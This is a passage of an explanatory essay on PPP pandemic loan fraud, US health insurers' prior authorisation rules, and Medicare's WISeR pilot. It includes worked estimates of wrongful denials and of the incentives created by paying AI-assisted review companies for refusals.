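Suspicious loans were concentrated among certain fintechs, firms that lend mainly online. About 23% of fintech loans had at least one warning sign, compared with 12% of all loans. Griffin and colleagues also found that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. Banking Dive, a trade publication, reported that a 2021 draft of the study listed nine fintechs among the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans.

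Online lending alone doesn't explain the problem. KTVZ, a news station, reported that the fintechs Square and Intuit had some of the lowest rates of it among all lenders. The difference seems to be how carefully each firm checked its applicants. Fintechs also gained market share over time. Dishonest borrowers may have sought out lenders that asked fewer questions, though according to the draft, fintechs probably also reached firms that would otherwise have gone without loans.

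Seven additional measures supported the fintech results, so they don't depend on one doubtful indicator. Griffin (2022) told Congress that he also runs a consultancy that investigates financial fraud, so he may have a professional interest in fraud being taken seriously. Still, the finding fits the incentives. Kruger argued that a middleman should have some exposure to fraud, and the SBA later recommended removing or redesigning the hold-harmless protection for the same reason.

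### Recovering the money

Congress had approved the fast payments "in hopes of recouping improper disbursements on the back end", according to the House Committee on Small Business staff. By May 2023, PPP and EIDL cases had led to 1,011 indictments and 526 convictions. The SBA expected to refer 744,000 funded loans, grants and awards from all its pandemic programmes for likely fraud, or about 1,400 for every conviction. One defendant may have taken out many loans, and convictions will keep rising because Congress has extended the time limit for prosecutions to ten years. Even so, the courts can't examine more than a small share of the suspected cases.

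The SBA also reported $30 billion in recoveries across its pandemic programmes. This includes money that borrowers repaid voluntarily or banks returned, so it doesn't measure how much stolen money the government got back. Some fraudsters had borrowed in other people's names, and the agency had to set up teams to release those victims from debts they had never agreed to. A wrongly approved loan can therefore directly harm the person whose identity was stolen, as well as costing taxpayers money.

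### What speed bought

In spring 2020, waiting was also harmful. A restaurant with no customers could have failed while a lender checked its tax records. One in ten American workers filed for unemployment between 15 March and 4 April, and by May the country had lost 21 million private-sector jobs. Reports suggested that up to 40% of businesses had closed.

Private-sector employment passed its pre-pandemic level by April 2022, and the SBA credits its relief programmes with helping. The employment totals can't show how many of those jobs the PPP saved, because many would have returned anyway when businesses reopened, and the PPP was only part of about $5 trillion in federal emergency relief. The first wave of SBA aid was also open to small employers whether or not the pandemic had hurt them, so some of the money must have gone to eligible firms that would have kept their staff without it.

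The benefit needed to outweigh the fraud is easier to estimate. If 8% of the money went to fraud and none of it came back, the programme lost an average of about $5,600 per loan. Granting loans without checks was then better than refusing everyone if an eligible firm would have lost more than about $6,000 without a loan. A loss that large seems likely for a firm close to failure, but less likely for one whose business had barely suffered.

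A short check before payment was an alternative to both approving and refusing everyone. If it had stopped half the fraud, it would have saved about $2,800 per application, so it was worth making if the delay cost each eligible firm less than about $3,000. A delay of several weeks might have cost more than that, but an automated search of the Treasury's system should have taken much less time. Paying quickly in 2020 is therefore easier to justify than paying without any checks.

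### Why the losses were so different

The two systems differed most in how much they could lose on one decision. At the lowest limit for US debit cards, $50, about 1,400 cardholders would have to spend the full amount and never repay it before their bank lost as much as the government could on one average PPP loan. The bank can also often recover an overdraft from the customer's next deposit, while a PPP borrower with a fake business could take the money and disappear.

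The card default is also harder to exploit than the PPP's. An outage usually comes without warning and may end within hours, and a thief in a shop still needs a card that passes the chip check. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, it can start declining stand-in requests for those cards. The PPP published its rules and accepted applications over many months, so criminals had time to organise. The SBA later identified 2,800 potential fraud networks, involving almost $2 billion, partly by finding links between loans that had looked normal on their own.

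The government could have limited unchecked payments, as card networks do, without making firms wait. Since a typical loan covered two and a half months of payroll, lenders could have paid one month's worth immediately and the rest after an automated check. The unchecked amount on an average loan would have fallen from $69,000 to about $28,000. Fraudsters could still have collected many first payments under different names, so the government would also have needed to check identities at the start.

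## Prior authorisation in US health plans, where no answer means no coverage

The pandemic loan programme paid first and checked later, but US health insurers check many expensive treatments before agreeing to cover them. Under this practice, called prior authorisation, a patient has no coverage for a treatment until the insurer approves it. Prior authorisation saves money and prevents some useless care, but it also blocks care that patients are entitled to. Patients or their doctors appeal only about one refusal in nine.

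### One request, from doctor to appeal

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is in hospital with a broken hip, and her doctor wants to move her to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. She is covered by Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, through a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs for a fixed payment per member. About such stays, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require approval, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023.

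The doctor's staff send the insurer the patient's diagnosis and records. The insurer checks that she is a member and that the treatment needs approval, then compares the request with its clinical guidelines, as state insurance regulators explain in NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025). She can enter the facility while she waits, but she or the facility may have to pay, so she will probably stay in hospital.

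Software can confirm a patient's membership, match the doctor's answers to the guidelines and approve a simple request at once. But Medicare Advantage rules require a doctor or another qualified health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. Plans may not rely solely on an algorithm to refuse, and fourteen states require a specialist in the patient's condition to review refusals, according to *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* (Howard and a colleague, 2025).

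Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven calendar days to decide a standard request, down from 14, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. The same limits apply to Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people on low incomes. Plans sold on the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act, still have 15 days for standard requests. If a Medicare Advantage insurer misses its deadline, the request counts as refused, and the patient can appeal but still has no coverage.

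If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can send more evidence and ask it to reconsider. The insurer may also approve only part of the request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two kinds of plan have no automatic outside review. From the first request to the last appeal, the insurer doesn't pay for the disputed care, so a patient who wins after three weeks may already have gone home without the therapy.

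Prior authorisation can also interrupt treatment that has already begun. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study of Medicare patients who were stable on oral cancer drugs when their plan introduced an approval requirement. Their next refill came about 10 days later than that of similar patients in other plans, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high. Some newer rules protect such patients. A Medicare Advantage approval must now last for the whole course of treatment, and Illinois, Tennessee and Wyoming require a new insurer to honour the previous insurer's approval for 90 days.

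### Why refusing is cheap for the insurer

An insurer that refuses a valid request saves the price of the treatment unless the patient appeals and wins, whereas a lender that turns away a good borrower loses the interest it would have earned.

For nursing facility requests in June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, according to the federal health department's inspector general in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). If an insurer wrongly refused 100 stays costing $16,000 each, and patients appealed and won at those rates, it would pay for about 17 stays and save more than $1.3 million, before the cost of handling appeals and paying for other care. In the earlier formula, the insurer's own cost of a wrongful denial can therefore be negative,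 in which case granting is never cheaper for it, however likely the request is to be valid.

This calculation probably overstates the saving, since people with valid requests are more likely to appeal. A patient who misses therapy may also fall again and need a more expensive hospital stay. Insurers must honour their contracts and want to keep their members, and they approved 88% of these nursing facility requests. But they have little financial reason to look for wrongful denials that nobody has challenged.

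### How often insurers refuse

A federal rule required insurers to publish their 2025 prior authorisation figures by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers. The figures exclude prescription drugs.

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
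| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The median response time was about a day in all three markets, but insurers don't have to publish how many decisions came after the deadline.

A high denial rate doesn't necessarily mean a strict insurer. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per Medicare Advantage member and refused 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Both therefore refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. Elevance's rate is lower because its members' doctors sent in far more requests that it approved.

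The overturn rate is based only on denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 67% doesn't mean that 67% of all denials are wrong. Few patients appeal, and those who do tend to have stronger cases. Some requests also lacked a document that the doctor supplied only on appeal. If the patient was entitled to the treatment, the denial was still wrongful, but the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. A phone call asking for the document might have prevented that denial, but more careful review wouldn't have.

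Overturn rates also depend on how willing each insurer is to reverse its own denials. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may examine appeals more closely because an independent reviewer will see any denial they uphold. For inpatient rehabilitation, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials on average, but individual insurers ranged from 14% to 86%, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. Differences between their patients seem unlikely to explain all of this variation.

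### How many requests are wrongly denied?

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests and refused 7.7% of them in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

For a lower limit, assume that every successful appeal corrected a wrongful denial and that every other refusal was right. The share of all requests wrongly denied is then

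0.077 × 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.7%.

If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the upper limit for the share of requests wrongly refused is 0.077 × 0.807, or 6.2%. This should be too high if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, although it also assumes that insurers were right whenever they rejected an appeal.

A third estimate comes from the inspector general's 2022 audit of a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, which found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules. Because the sample was random, this estimate doesn't depend on who appealed.

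| Assumption | Share of all requests wrongly denied | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the successfully appealed denials were wrong | 0.7% | 380,000 |
| 13% of denials were wrong, as in the audit | 1.0% | 530,000 |
| Unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones | 6.2% | 3.3 million |

The audit suggests that the true figure is near the bottom of the range, but this doesn't fit the appeals data very well. Appeals overturned 9.3% of all denials in 2024. If only 13% of denials were wrong, patients would have had to find and overturn about 70% of the wrongful ones while appealing only 11.5% of the total. It seems more likely that the error rate in 2024 was above 13%, or that many appeals succeeded because of new documents or because the insurer didn't want to contest them. If half of the successful appeals depended on a new document, the lower limit for reviewers' own mistakes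 would fall to about 0.4%.

None of these estimates includes requests that doctors never made because they expected a refusal or wanted to avoid the paperwork. AcademyHealth considers these unmade requests the largest effect of prior authorisation. As with borrowers whom every lender turns away, nobody records what would have happened to the patients affected.

### What prior authorisation saves

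Doctors and hospitals usually earn more by providing more care, and insured patients pay only part of the price. Howard and a co-author argue that only insurers have a financial reason to reduce low-value care.

Spending can rise sharply without that check. AcademyHealth reports that traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a bandage-like treatment for wounds, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted these products, spent about 93% less on them for similar patients. A Medicare pilot of prior authorisation that began in 2026 includes skin substitutes.

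Medicare had earlier introduced prior authorisation for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, a service with a record of improper use. Researchers compared states with and without the requirement, using data on 1.7 million people. Spending on the rides fell by 77% and total Medicare spending per person fell by 2.4%. They found no worsening in the measures of health and access they tracked.

The strongest evidence on drugs comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), which studied people on low incomes in Medicare's drug programme. Many of them don't choose a plan, so Medicare assigns them one at random. Some plans required approval for a given drug and others did not. These patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so price differences could not explain the results.

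Requiring approval reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. Overall, the restrictions saved about $96 per person per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs, a figure based on earlier estimates of the cost of each request. In a simulation that extended the requirement to every drug, the added paperwork cost more than the extension saved, so the results support requiring approval only for selected drugs.

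Whether the savings were worth it depends on which patients gave up their drugs. Brot and colleagues estimated how much patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they gave up. Compared with a net saving of $86 per person per year, the loss would have been about $56 if the restrictions had deterred only the patients who valued a drug least, and about $207 if they had deterred patients at random. The estimates of health effects were too imprecise to settle the question.

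Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, found that prior authorisation had less selective effects on the use of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) drugs in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme. Some plans required approval only for patients above or below a certain age, so the researchers compared patients just on either side of the limit, using plans without that limit as a check. The requirement reduced use of the drugs by 14.7%.

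Prior authorisation did screen patients to some extent. Use fell by 24.2% among patients who didn't appear to meet the main condition for approval, an ADHD diagnosis, and by 17.6% among those who did. But most people taking the drugs had a diagnosis, so patients with one accounted for about 81% of the total fall. Alpert and Sun conclude that the burden of applying, rather than better targeting, caused most of the reduction. Their data didn't record every diagnosis, so they used a machine-learning model to fill the gaps. Some plans also had further conditions, so a few of the apparently eligible patients might have been ineligible.

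These studies support requiring approval when a treatment is expensive, often misused and easy to replace. They offer much less support for requiring it across thousands of services, and they don't show that silence should mean refusal. An insurer could still review doubtful requests even if the law counted a missed deadline as approval.

### When silence means yes

Several states have adopted deemed approval. North Dakota's rule took effect in January 2026 and gives insurers seven calendar days for non-urgent requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. If an insurer misses the deadline, the treatment counts as approved, according to Becker's *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (2026), which describes Nebraska's new response requirements as similar. Michigan and New Hampshire also treat an insurer's silence as approval.

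Tennessee law requires an insurer, within seven days of a non-urgent request, to decide, to ask for all the further information it needs or, except for drugs, to give notice that it questions whether the treatment is medically necessary. Once the doctor supplies the missing information, the insurer has five more days. The whole process may take no more than 17 days, and a doctor who hasn't sent the documents by then must start again.

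In New Jersey, an insurer that misses its deadline for answering a request for approval can't later reject the claim on the ground that nobody authorised the treatment. This protection seems narrower than full approval, since the insurer can still reject the claim on other grounds. If a hospital or doctor doesn't answer the insurer's request for information within 72 hours, the request for approval counts as withdrawn. These rules give both sides a reason to reply, but the patient bears the loss if the doctor's office is slow.

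An insurer can comply with any of these laws by refusing requests before time runs out. Suppose it has 100 unread requests on the last day and would have approved 88 of them if it had reviewed them properly. Refusing them all would produce 88 wrongful denials, and at the 2024 appeal rate only about 10 of those patients would appeal. An insurer can also ask for more documents just before the deadline. In New Jersey, a difficult question sent on the Friday before a holiday weekend could cause a request to be withdrawn before anyone at the doctor's office had read the question.

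AcademyHealth found no rigorous evaluation of time limits, and expects the new federal limits to produce more denials if they work as intended. The limits require faster decisions but set no standard for accuracy. The median response takes about a day, so most requests would never reach a seven-day limit, and deemed approval mainly helps patients with the slowest cases. States could learn more by requiring insurers to report how many requests they approved by missing the deadline and how many they refused on the last day allowed.

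Most of these state laws also don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays for workers' care itself instead of buying insurance. These plans cover most workers who get health coverage through their jobs.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

Other laws restrict what software can do. A Washington State law that took effect in June 2026 lets an algorithm approve a request but not deny one without a health professional's review. California has reserved medical refusals for licensed clinicians since January 2025. These laws make refusing a request slightly more work than approving it. Requests that the software can't approve go to a person, so uncertainty no longer leads straight to refusal.

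The extra cost matters mainly for cheap treatments. If a clinician's review costs an insurer $50, approving a $40 test is cheaper than contesting it. The same $50 would hardly discourage an insurer from contesting a $16,000 stay in a nursing facility.

Combining these laws with deemed approval makes both harder to evade. An insurer with 100 unread requests can't have its software refuse them all just before the deadline, because a clinician must review each one. Without deemed approval, though, the insurer can leave a request unanswered, and the patient has no coverage. It can also give a clinician a long list of recommended refusals and very little time for each. The clinician's signature would satisfy a weakly worded law even if the software had effectively made the decision.

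Medicare Advantage plans already had to have a clinician review medical refusals in June 2024, yet insurers later reversed 95% of the appealed nursing facility denials from that month. Many doubtful refusals evidently get through despite human review. Washington's law also lets the state's insurance commissioner audit how insurers use AI, which could show how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

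Better evidence may come from a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Former members' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, accusing the company of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's November 2023 report, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

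In February 2025, the judge dismissed some claims but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. Potter, a prominent critic of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that by late September 2026 the company had been forced to turn over internal information. The documents may show whether staff were free to depart from the tool's estimates. The often-quoted "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and refers to denials reversed on appeal, so it is no better a guide to all denials than the other overturn rates.

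The inspector general's figures give the plaintiffs some indirect support. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, handled half of all nursing facility requests in June 2024. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. But these figures cover admissions rather than length of stay, and they don't show what part, if any, nH Predict played.

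### Exemptions for trusted doctors

At least ten states have "gold card" laws, which exempt doctors from prior authorisation if insurers have usually approved their requests. To qualify in Texas, a doctor must have made at least five requests for a particular service within a year, and the insurer must have approved at least 90% of them. The doctor can then provide that service to the insurer's members for at least a year without asking first. The default for those patients becomes approval, based on the doctor's record instead of the individual case.

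Texas regulators reported that only 3% of doctors had qualified for the exemption, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*, and the law covers only about a fifth of the state's market. Doctors have to qualify separately for each service and with each insurer. The 90% rule is also harder to meet with few requests, because a doctor with between five and nine must have every one approved, so a single wrongful denial that nobody reverses can disqualify them.

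Insurers can further reduce the number of gold-card exemptions by dropping the approval requirement for services they nearly always approve. Doctors then submit only the more contentious requests, so fewer of them reach a 90% approval rate. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade group, says that plans do use approval rates to decide which requirements to drop. This may be sensible, and it helps everyone who needs those services, but it means that a low number of gold cards could reflect either a failed law or an insurer that has removed its least useful checks.

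Doctors can also inflate their approval rate by submitting many easy requests. Large medical groups have more staff to manage the paperwork, so they may earn exemptions more easily than small practices whose medical judgement is just as good. A doctor who no longer has to justify a treatment may also order it too freely. AcademyHealth found no study that measured the effect of gold cards on spending or patients' health. A project at the Wharton business school, *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, is now examining whether periodic audits of exempt doctors can replace advance approval.

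Insurers have also promised to reduce prior authorisation voluntarily, and dozens signed a pledge in June 2025. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) reported in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that, a year later, AHIP had counted 6.5 million fewer prior authorisations, a fall of 11%, but some insurers had backed away from parts of the pledge. Doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association in December 2025 still reported about 40 requests a week, roughly the same as before.

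Both the pledge and the gold card laws still let insurers refuse payment after treatment. Even when a doctor is exempt from prior authorisation, the insurer can later decide that the treatment wasn't medically necessary and decline to pay, according to NAIC. Early hospital billing data suggest that such denials are rising as prior authorisation falls. The patient has been treated by then, but the hospital or the patient may be left with the bill. Hospitals that expect such denials may become reluctant to treat without written approval, even where the law no longer requires it.

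## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which used both defaults

Unlike private Medicare Advantage plans, traditional Medicare has mostly paid first and checked later. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states that checks some services before paying, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of service, and they earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse. In the first few months, one company planned to approve every request because its software wasn't ready, while others left patients waiting weeks for an answer.

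### Asking first or treating first

Before the pilot, a doctor usually treated the patient and then sent a claim to one of the regional contractors that pay Medicare's bills. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision about the pilot, these contractors reviewed only a small percentage of claims before paying them, and the government paid for the reviews. A contractor therefore earned nothing extra by refusing a claim.

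The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose services for the pilot that it considers vulnerable to fraud and overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. It left out emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington each have one reviewing company, so a doctor who finds that company slow or unfair can't send the request to another.

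Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask the company for approval before treating the patient. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare will generally pay the claim. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. Silence doesn't count as approval, so a patient whose doctor has asked first usually goes without the treatment until the company replies.

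The doctor can also treat the patient without asking for approval first. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company requests the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. If they don't arrive in time, the contractor refuses the claim. In Ohio, the contractor can refuse a claim even if the doctor sent the records. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a notice from CGS, the state's contractor, warns that the reviewing company can't match documents to a claim if they come with the wrong cover sheet.

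If a clinic asks for approval before treating, the patient has to wait, but the doctor learns in advance whether Medicare is likely to pay. Treating first avoids the wait, but the clinic may never be paid. A clinic might take that risk for an injection, but it is less likely to for a nerve stimulator, since Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Patients who need the most expensive treatments will therefore probably have to wait for approval.

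### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the company for each refusal that stands. For a request made in advance, the payment is

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the *regional benchmark*, the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The *discount*, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The formula includes it because the company can't take credit for those savings. The *payment rate* is 25%. The *quality adjustment*, q, is 1 if the company scores at least 85% on CMS's quality measures, 0.95 for a score of 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for a lower score. When the company reviews a claim after treatment, the actual amount at stake replaces B.

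Suppose the benchmark for the nerve stimulator is $17,200, the discount is 5%, and the company has a top quality score. A refusal that stands then earns the company $17,200 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1, or $4,085. Suppose also that approving a request by software costs the company $20 and refusing one costs $120, because a clinician must review every refusal.

| What happens to the request | Payment from CMS | Cost of reviews | Company's gain or loss |
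|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| The company refuses it and the refusal stands | $4,085 | $120 | +$3,965 |
| The company refuses it, then approves it when the doctor resubmits | $0 | $140 | −$140 |
| The company refuses it, then the refusal is overturned on appeal | $0 | $120 | −$120 |

The company loses a little on every approval and slightly more on a refusal that doesn't stand. But a refusal that stands earns it far more than these losses, so refusing is more profitable than approving if the refusal has even a 3% chance of standing. If Medicare paid $600 for an injection, a refusal that stood would earn the company only about $143, and it would need a 74% chance of standing to be worth more than an approval. The incentive to refuse is therefore much stronger for expensive services.

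A Medicare Advantage insurer saves the full price of a treatment it refuses, while a WISeR company receives at most a quarter of that. But the company has no members to lose and doesn't pay for anyone's later care, so it lacks an insurer's reasons to limit refusals.

### How well the safeguards work

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the payment rules discourage wrongful denials. A company gets only one payment per patient for a given service and must handle resubmissions at its own expense. That might deter a careless refusal of a $600 injection, but for the stimulator, a single payment would cover 34 clinician reviews.

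The protection also weakens after 120 days, because CMS then treats a repeated request as new. If a doctor resubmits after that and the company approves the treatment, the company apparently keeps its payment for the original refusal, even though Medicare now pays for the treatment.

CMS also takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. But a doctor can't appeal the refusal of an advance request directly. They must first warn the patient that Medicare isn't expected to pay, provide the treatment, submit a claim that Medicare is bound to deny, and then appeal that denial. Appeals are already uncommon in Medicare Advantage, where nobody has to provide the treatment first, so they may be even rarer under WISeR. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps the payment.

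Companies may also refuse a request because it contains technical errors or too little information. CMS's payment conditions don't appear to exclude such refusals, so a company could earn $4,085 because a busy clinic never corrected a form.

The requirement for a clinician to review every refusal is harder to assess. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, according to government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. That is roughly 170 refusals per company each working day. At 15 minutes per case, five or six full-time clinicians at each company could review them, so the number alone doesn't show that reviewers were accepting the software's recommendations without checking them. EFF worries that people tend to be influenced by an AI system's recommendation even when they take the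 time to review it.

The quality adjustment is too small to matter much. A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses 10% of each payment, or about $409 for a stimulator. A company with 1,000 refusals that were not overturned could make up the loss with another 112.

CMS has more power over the companies than the formula alone gives it. It audits decisions, and it can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, so a company that expects six years of income has good reason to avoid early removal. The extent to which these powers protect patients depends on whether CMS notices wrongful denials and is willing to act on them.

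### A launch that failed in both directions

About a month before the start date, Innovaccer, the company reviewing requests in Ohio, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that the rest hadn't been fully tested. CMS had announced the pilot only six months before the launch and chose not to delay it. Innovaccer therefore planned to approve every advance request until its software was ready, and told the agency that "auto-affirming is the only path available". Some features were still unfinished in April. It isn't clear how many requests the company approved this way.

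In other states, companies that couldn't keep up left requests unanswered. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, Zyter hadn't sent any decision letters to doctors or patients. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. EFF found a status report listing one request, in an unnamed state, that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

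Patients in Ohio also had to wait, despite Innovaccer's plan. A doctor who gets an approval must put a tracking number on the claim. The regional contractor's computer system issues that number, and the reviewing company passes it on. In March, one Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for a number while patients' operations were cancelled. Innovaccer may not have meant to approve those requests automatically. If it did, the approvals were useless until the numbers arrived, so a later component determined the outcome, as with Cloudflare's bot scores.

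Another Ohio provider described patients "calling our offices crying in pain". CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes the case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The two round trips took ten hours.

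The evidence on delays comes largely from people with reasons to dislike the pilot. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democratic opponent of WISeR, used data from 16 Washington hospitals. Procedures that they had previously completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, and providers who fill in feedback forms may be the unhappiest ones. But CMS confirmed the backlogs in its own letters.

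### Who paid for each mistake

When a company approves an unnecessary injection, Medicare pays for it and the patient runs a small risk of bleeding or infection. But Medicare would probably have paid for the same injection under the old system in 2025, so approving everything in Ohio cost it little beyond the savings it had hoped to make.

By August, Innovaccer was approving about 80% of cases, according to its slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). For a rough estimate of when automatic approval was worthwhile, suppose that the same share of January's requests was valid and that an injection costs Medicare $600. Automatically approving 100 requests would waste $12,000 on 20 unnecessary injections and spare 80 patients a delay. That is $150 for each patient with a valid request, which seems a reasonable price for avoiding several weeks of severe back pain.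 For a nerve stimulator at $17,200, the cost would be $4,300 per patient with a valid request, which is much harder to justify to avoid a short delay.

The two failures gave the companies different incentives. Innovaccer earned nothing from approvals, so it had a strong reason to finish its software. But a company with a backlog could still collect its full share for any refusals it eventually issued, minus a quality penalty of up to 10%. Unless CMS stepped in, patients and clinics bore most of the harm from the delay.

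Innovaccer's online portal was still not working six weeks after its original deadline, so CMS warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. CMS also made Virtix Health, the Washington company, submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour target, according to the law firm Parker Poe's summary, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). These measures may have helped, but they came after many patients had waited.

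While its portals were being set up, CMS also reminded doctors that they could skip the advance request and have the claim reviewed after treatment. This was a sensible fallback for patients, who could get treated during a backlog. But clinics risked not being paid if the companies reviewing the claims, which were struggling to send out letters, decided against them.

### Whether the refusals were right

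Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and CMS wrote to it in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". Innovaccer approved about 80% of requests, but over a later period, after doctors had had time to learn the rules. Medicare's coverage rules also vary somewhat between regions. Since CMS picked services with a history of abuse, a fairly high refusal rate could be correct.

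Innovaccer logged 45,000 cases between May and August, but it dismissed about 22% of them for reasons such as an ineligible provider and was still waiting for records on another 15%. If its 80% approval rate applies to the rest, it refused about 5,700. The share of WISeR refusals that were wrongful is unknown, because nobody has yet published an independent check of a random sample, like the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage.

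Doctors with good records can now skip some of the reviews. CMS's exemption programme covers providers who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Virtix set it at 80% when it launched its programme in June. Requests for different services count towards the same total, which makes the exemption easier to get than a Texas gold card. The company can check up to ten of an exempt provider's claims a year, and Medicare takes back the money for any that weren't medically necessary. Innovaccer doesn't expect to start its programme until early 2027.

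### The government's case and the first results

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that the pilot only enforces existing coverage rules. CMS wants companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A doctor who gets approval in advance also no longer has to worry that Medicare will later refuse to pay.

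KFF expected the first-year impact to be modest. About 207,500 people in the six states used one of the listed services in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on these services, mostly because their price had risen sharply. A separate nationwide change to payment rates was expected to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. The other services cost about $2 billion nationwide. If the six states' share of that spending matches their share of patients, they spend roughly $400 million a year on those services.

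The first results appeared in November. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that used electronic health records to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and used the other services studied nearly 20% less. A fall of that size, applied to $400 million, would save $60 million to $80 million a year, before paying the companies or counting the extra work for clinics.

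The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed, so some of the early drop may have been treatment that was delayed until the backlogs cleared. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missed care was wasteful or necessary. Comparing Ohio with the other states might help explain the fall. If use also dropped in Ohio while Innovaccer was approving everything, the cause must have been the paperwork, the delays or doctors' expectations of a refusal.

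CMS may add services in future years. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities, and states that some additions would need urgent decisions. An unanswered request would be much more dangerous for those services than for most current ones, so the case for treating silence as approval would be stronger.

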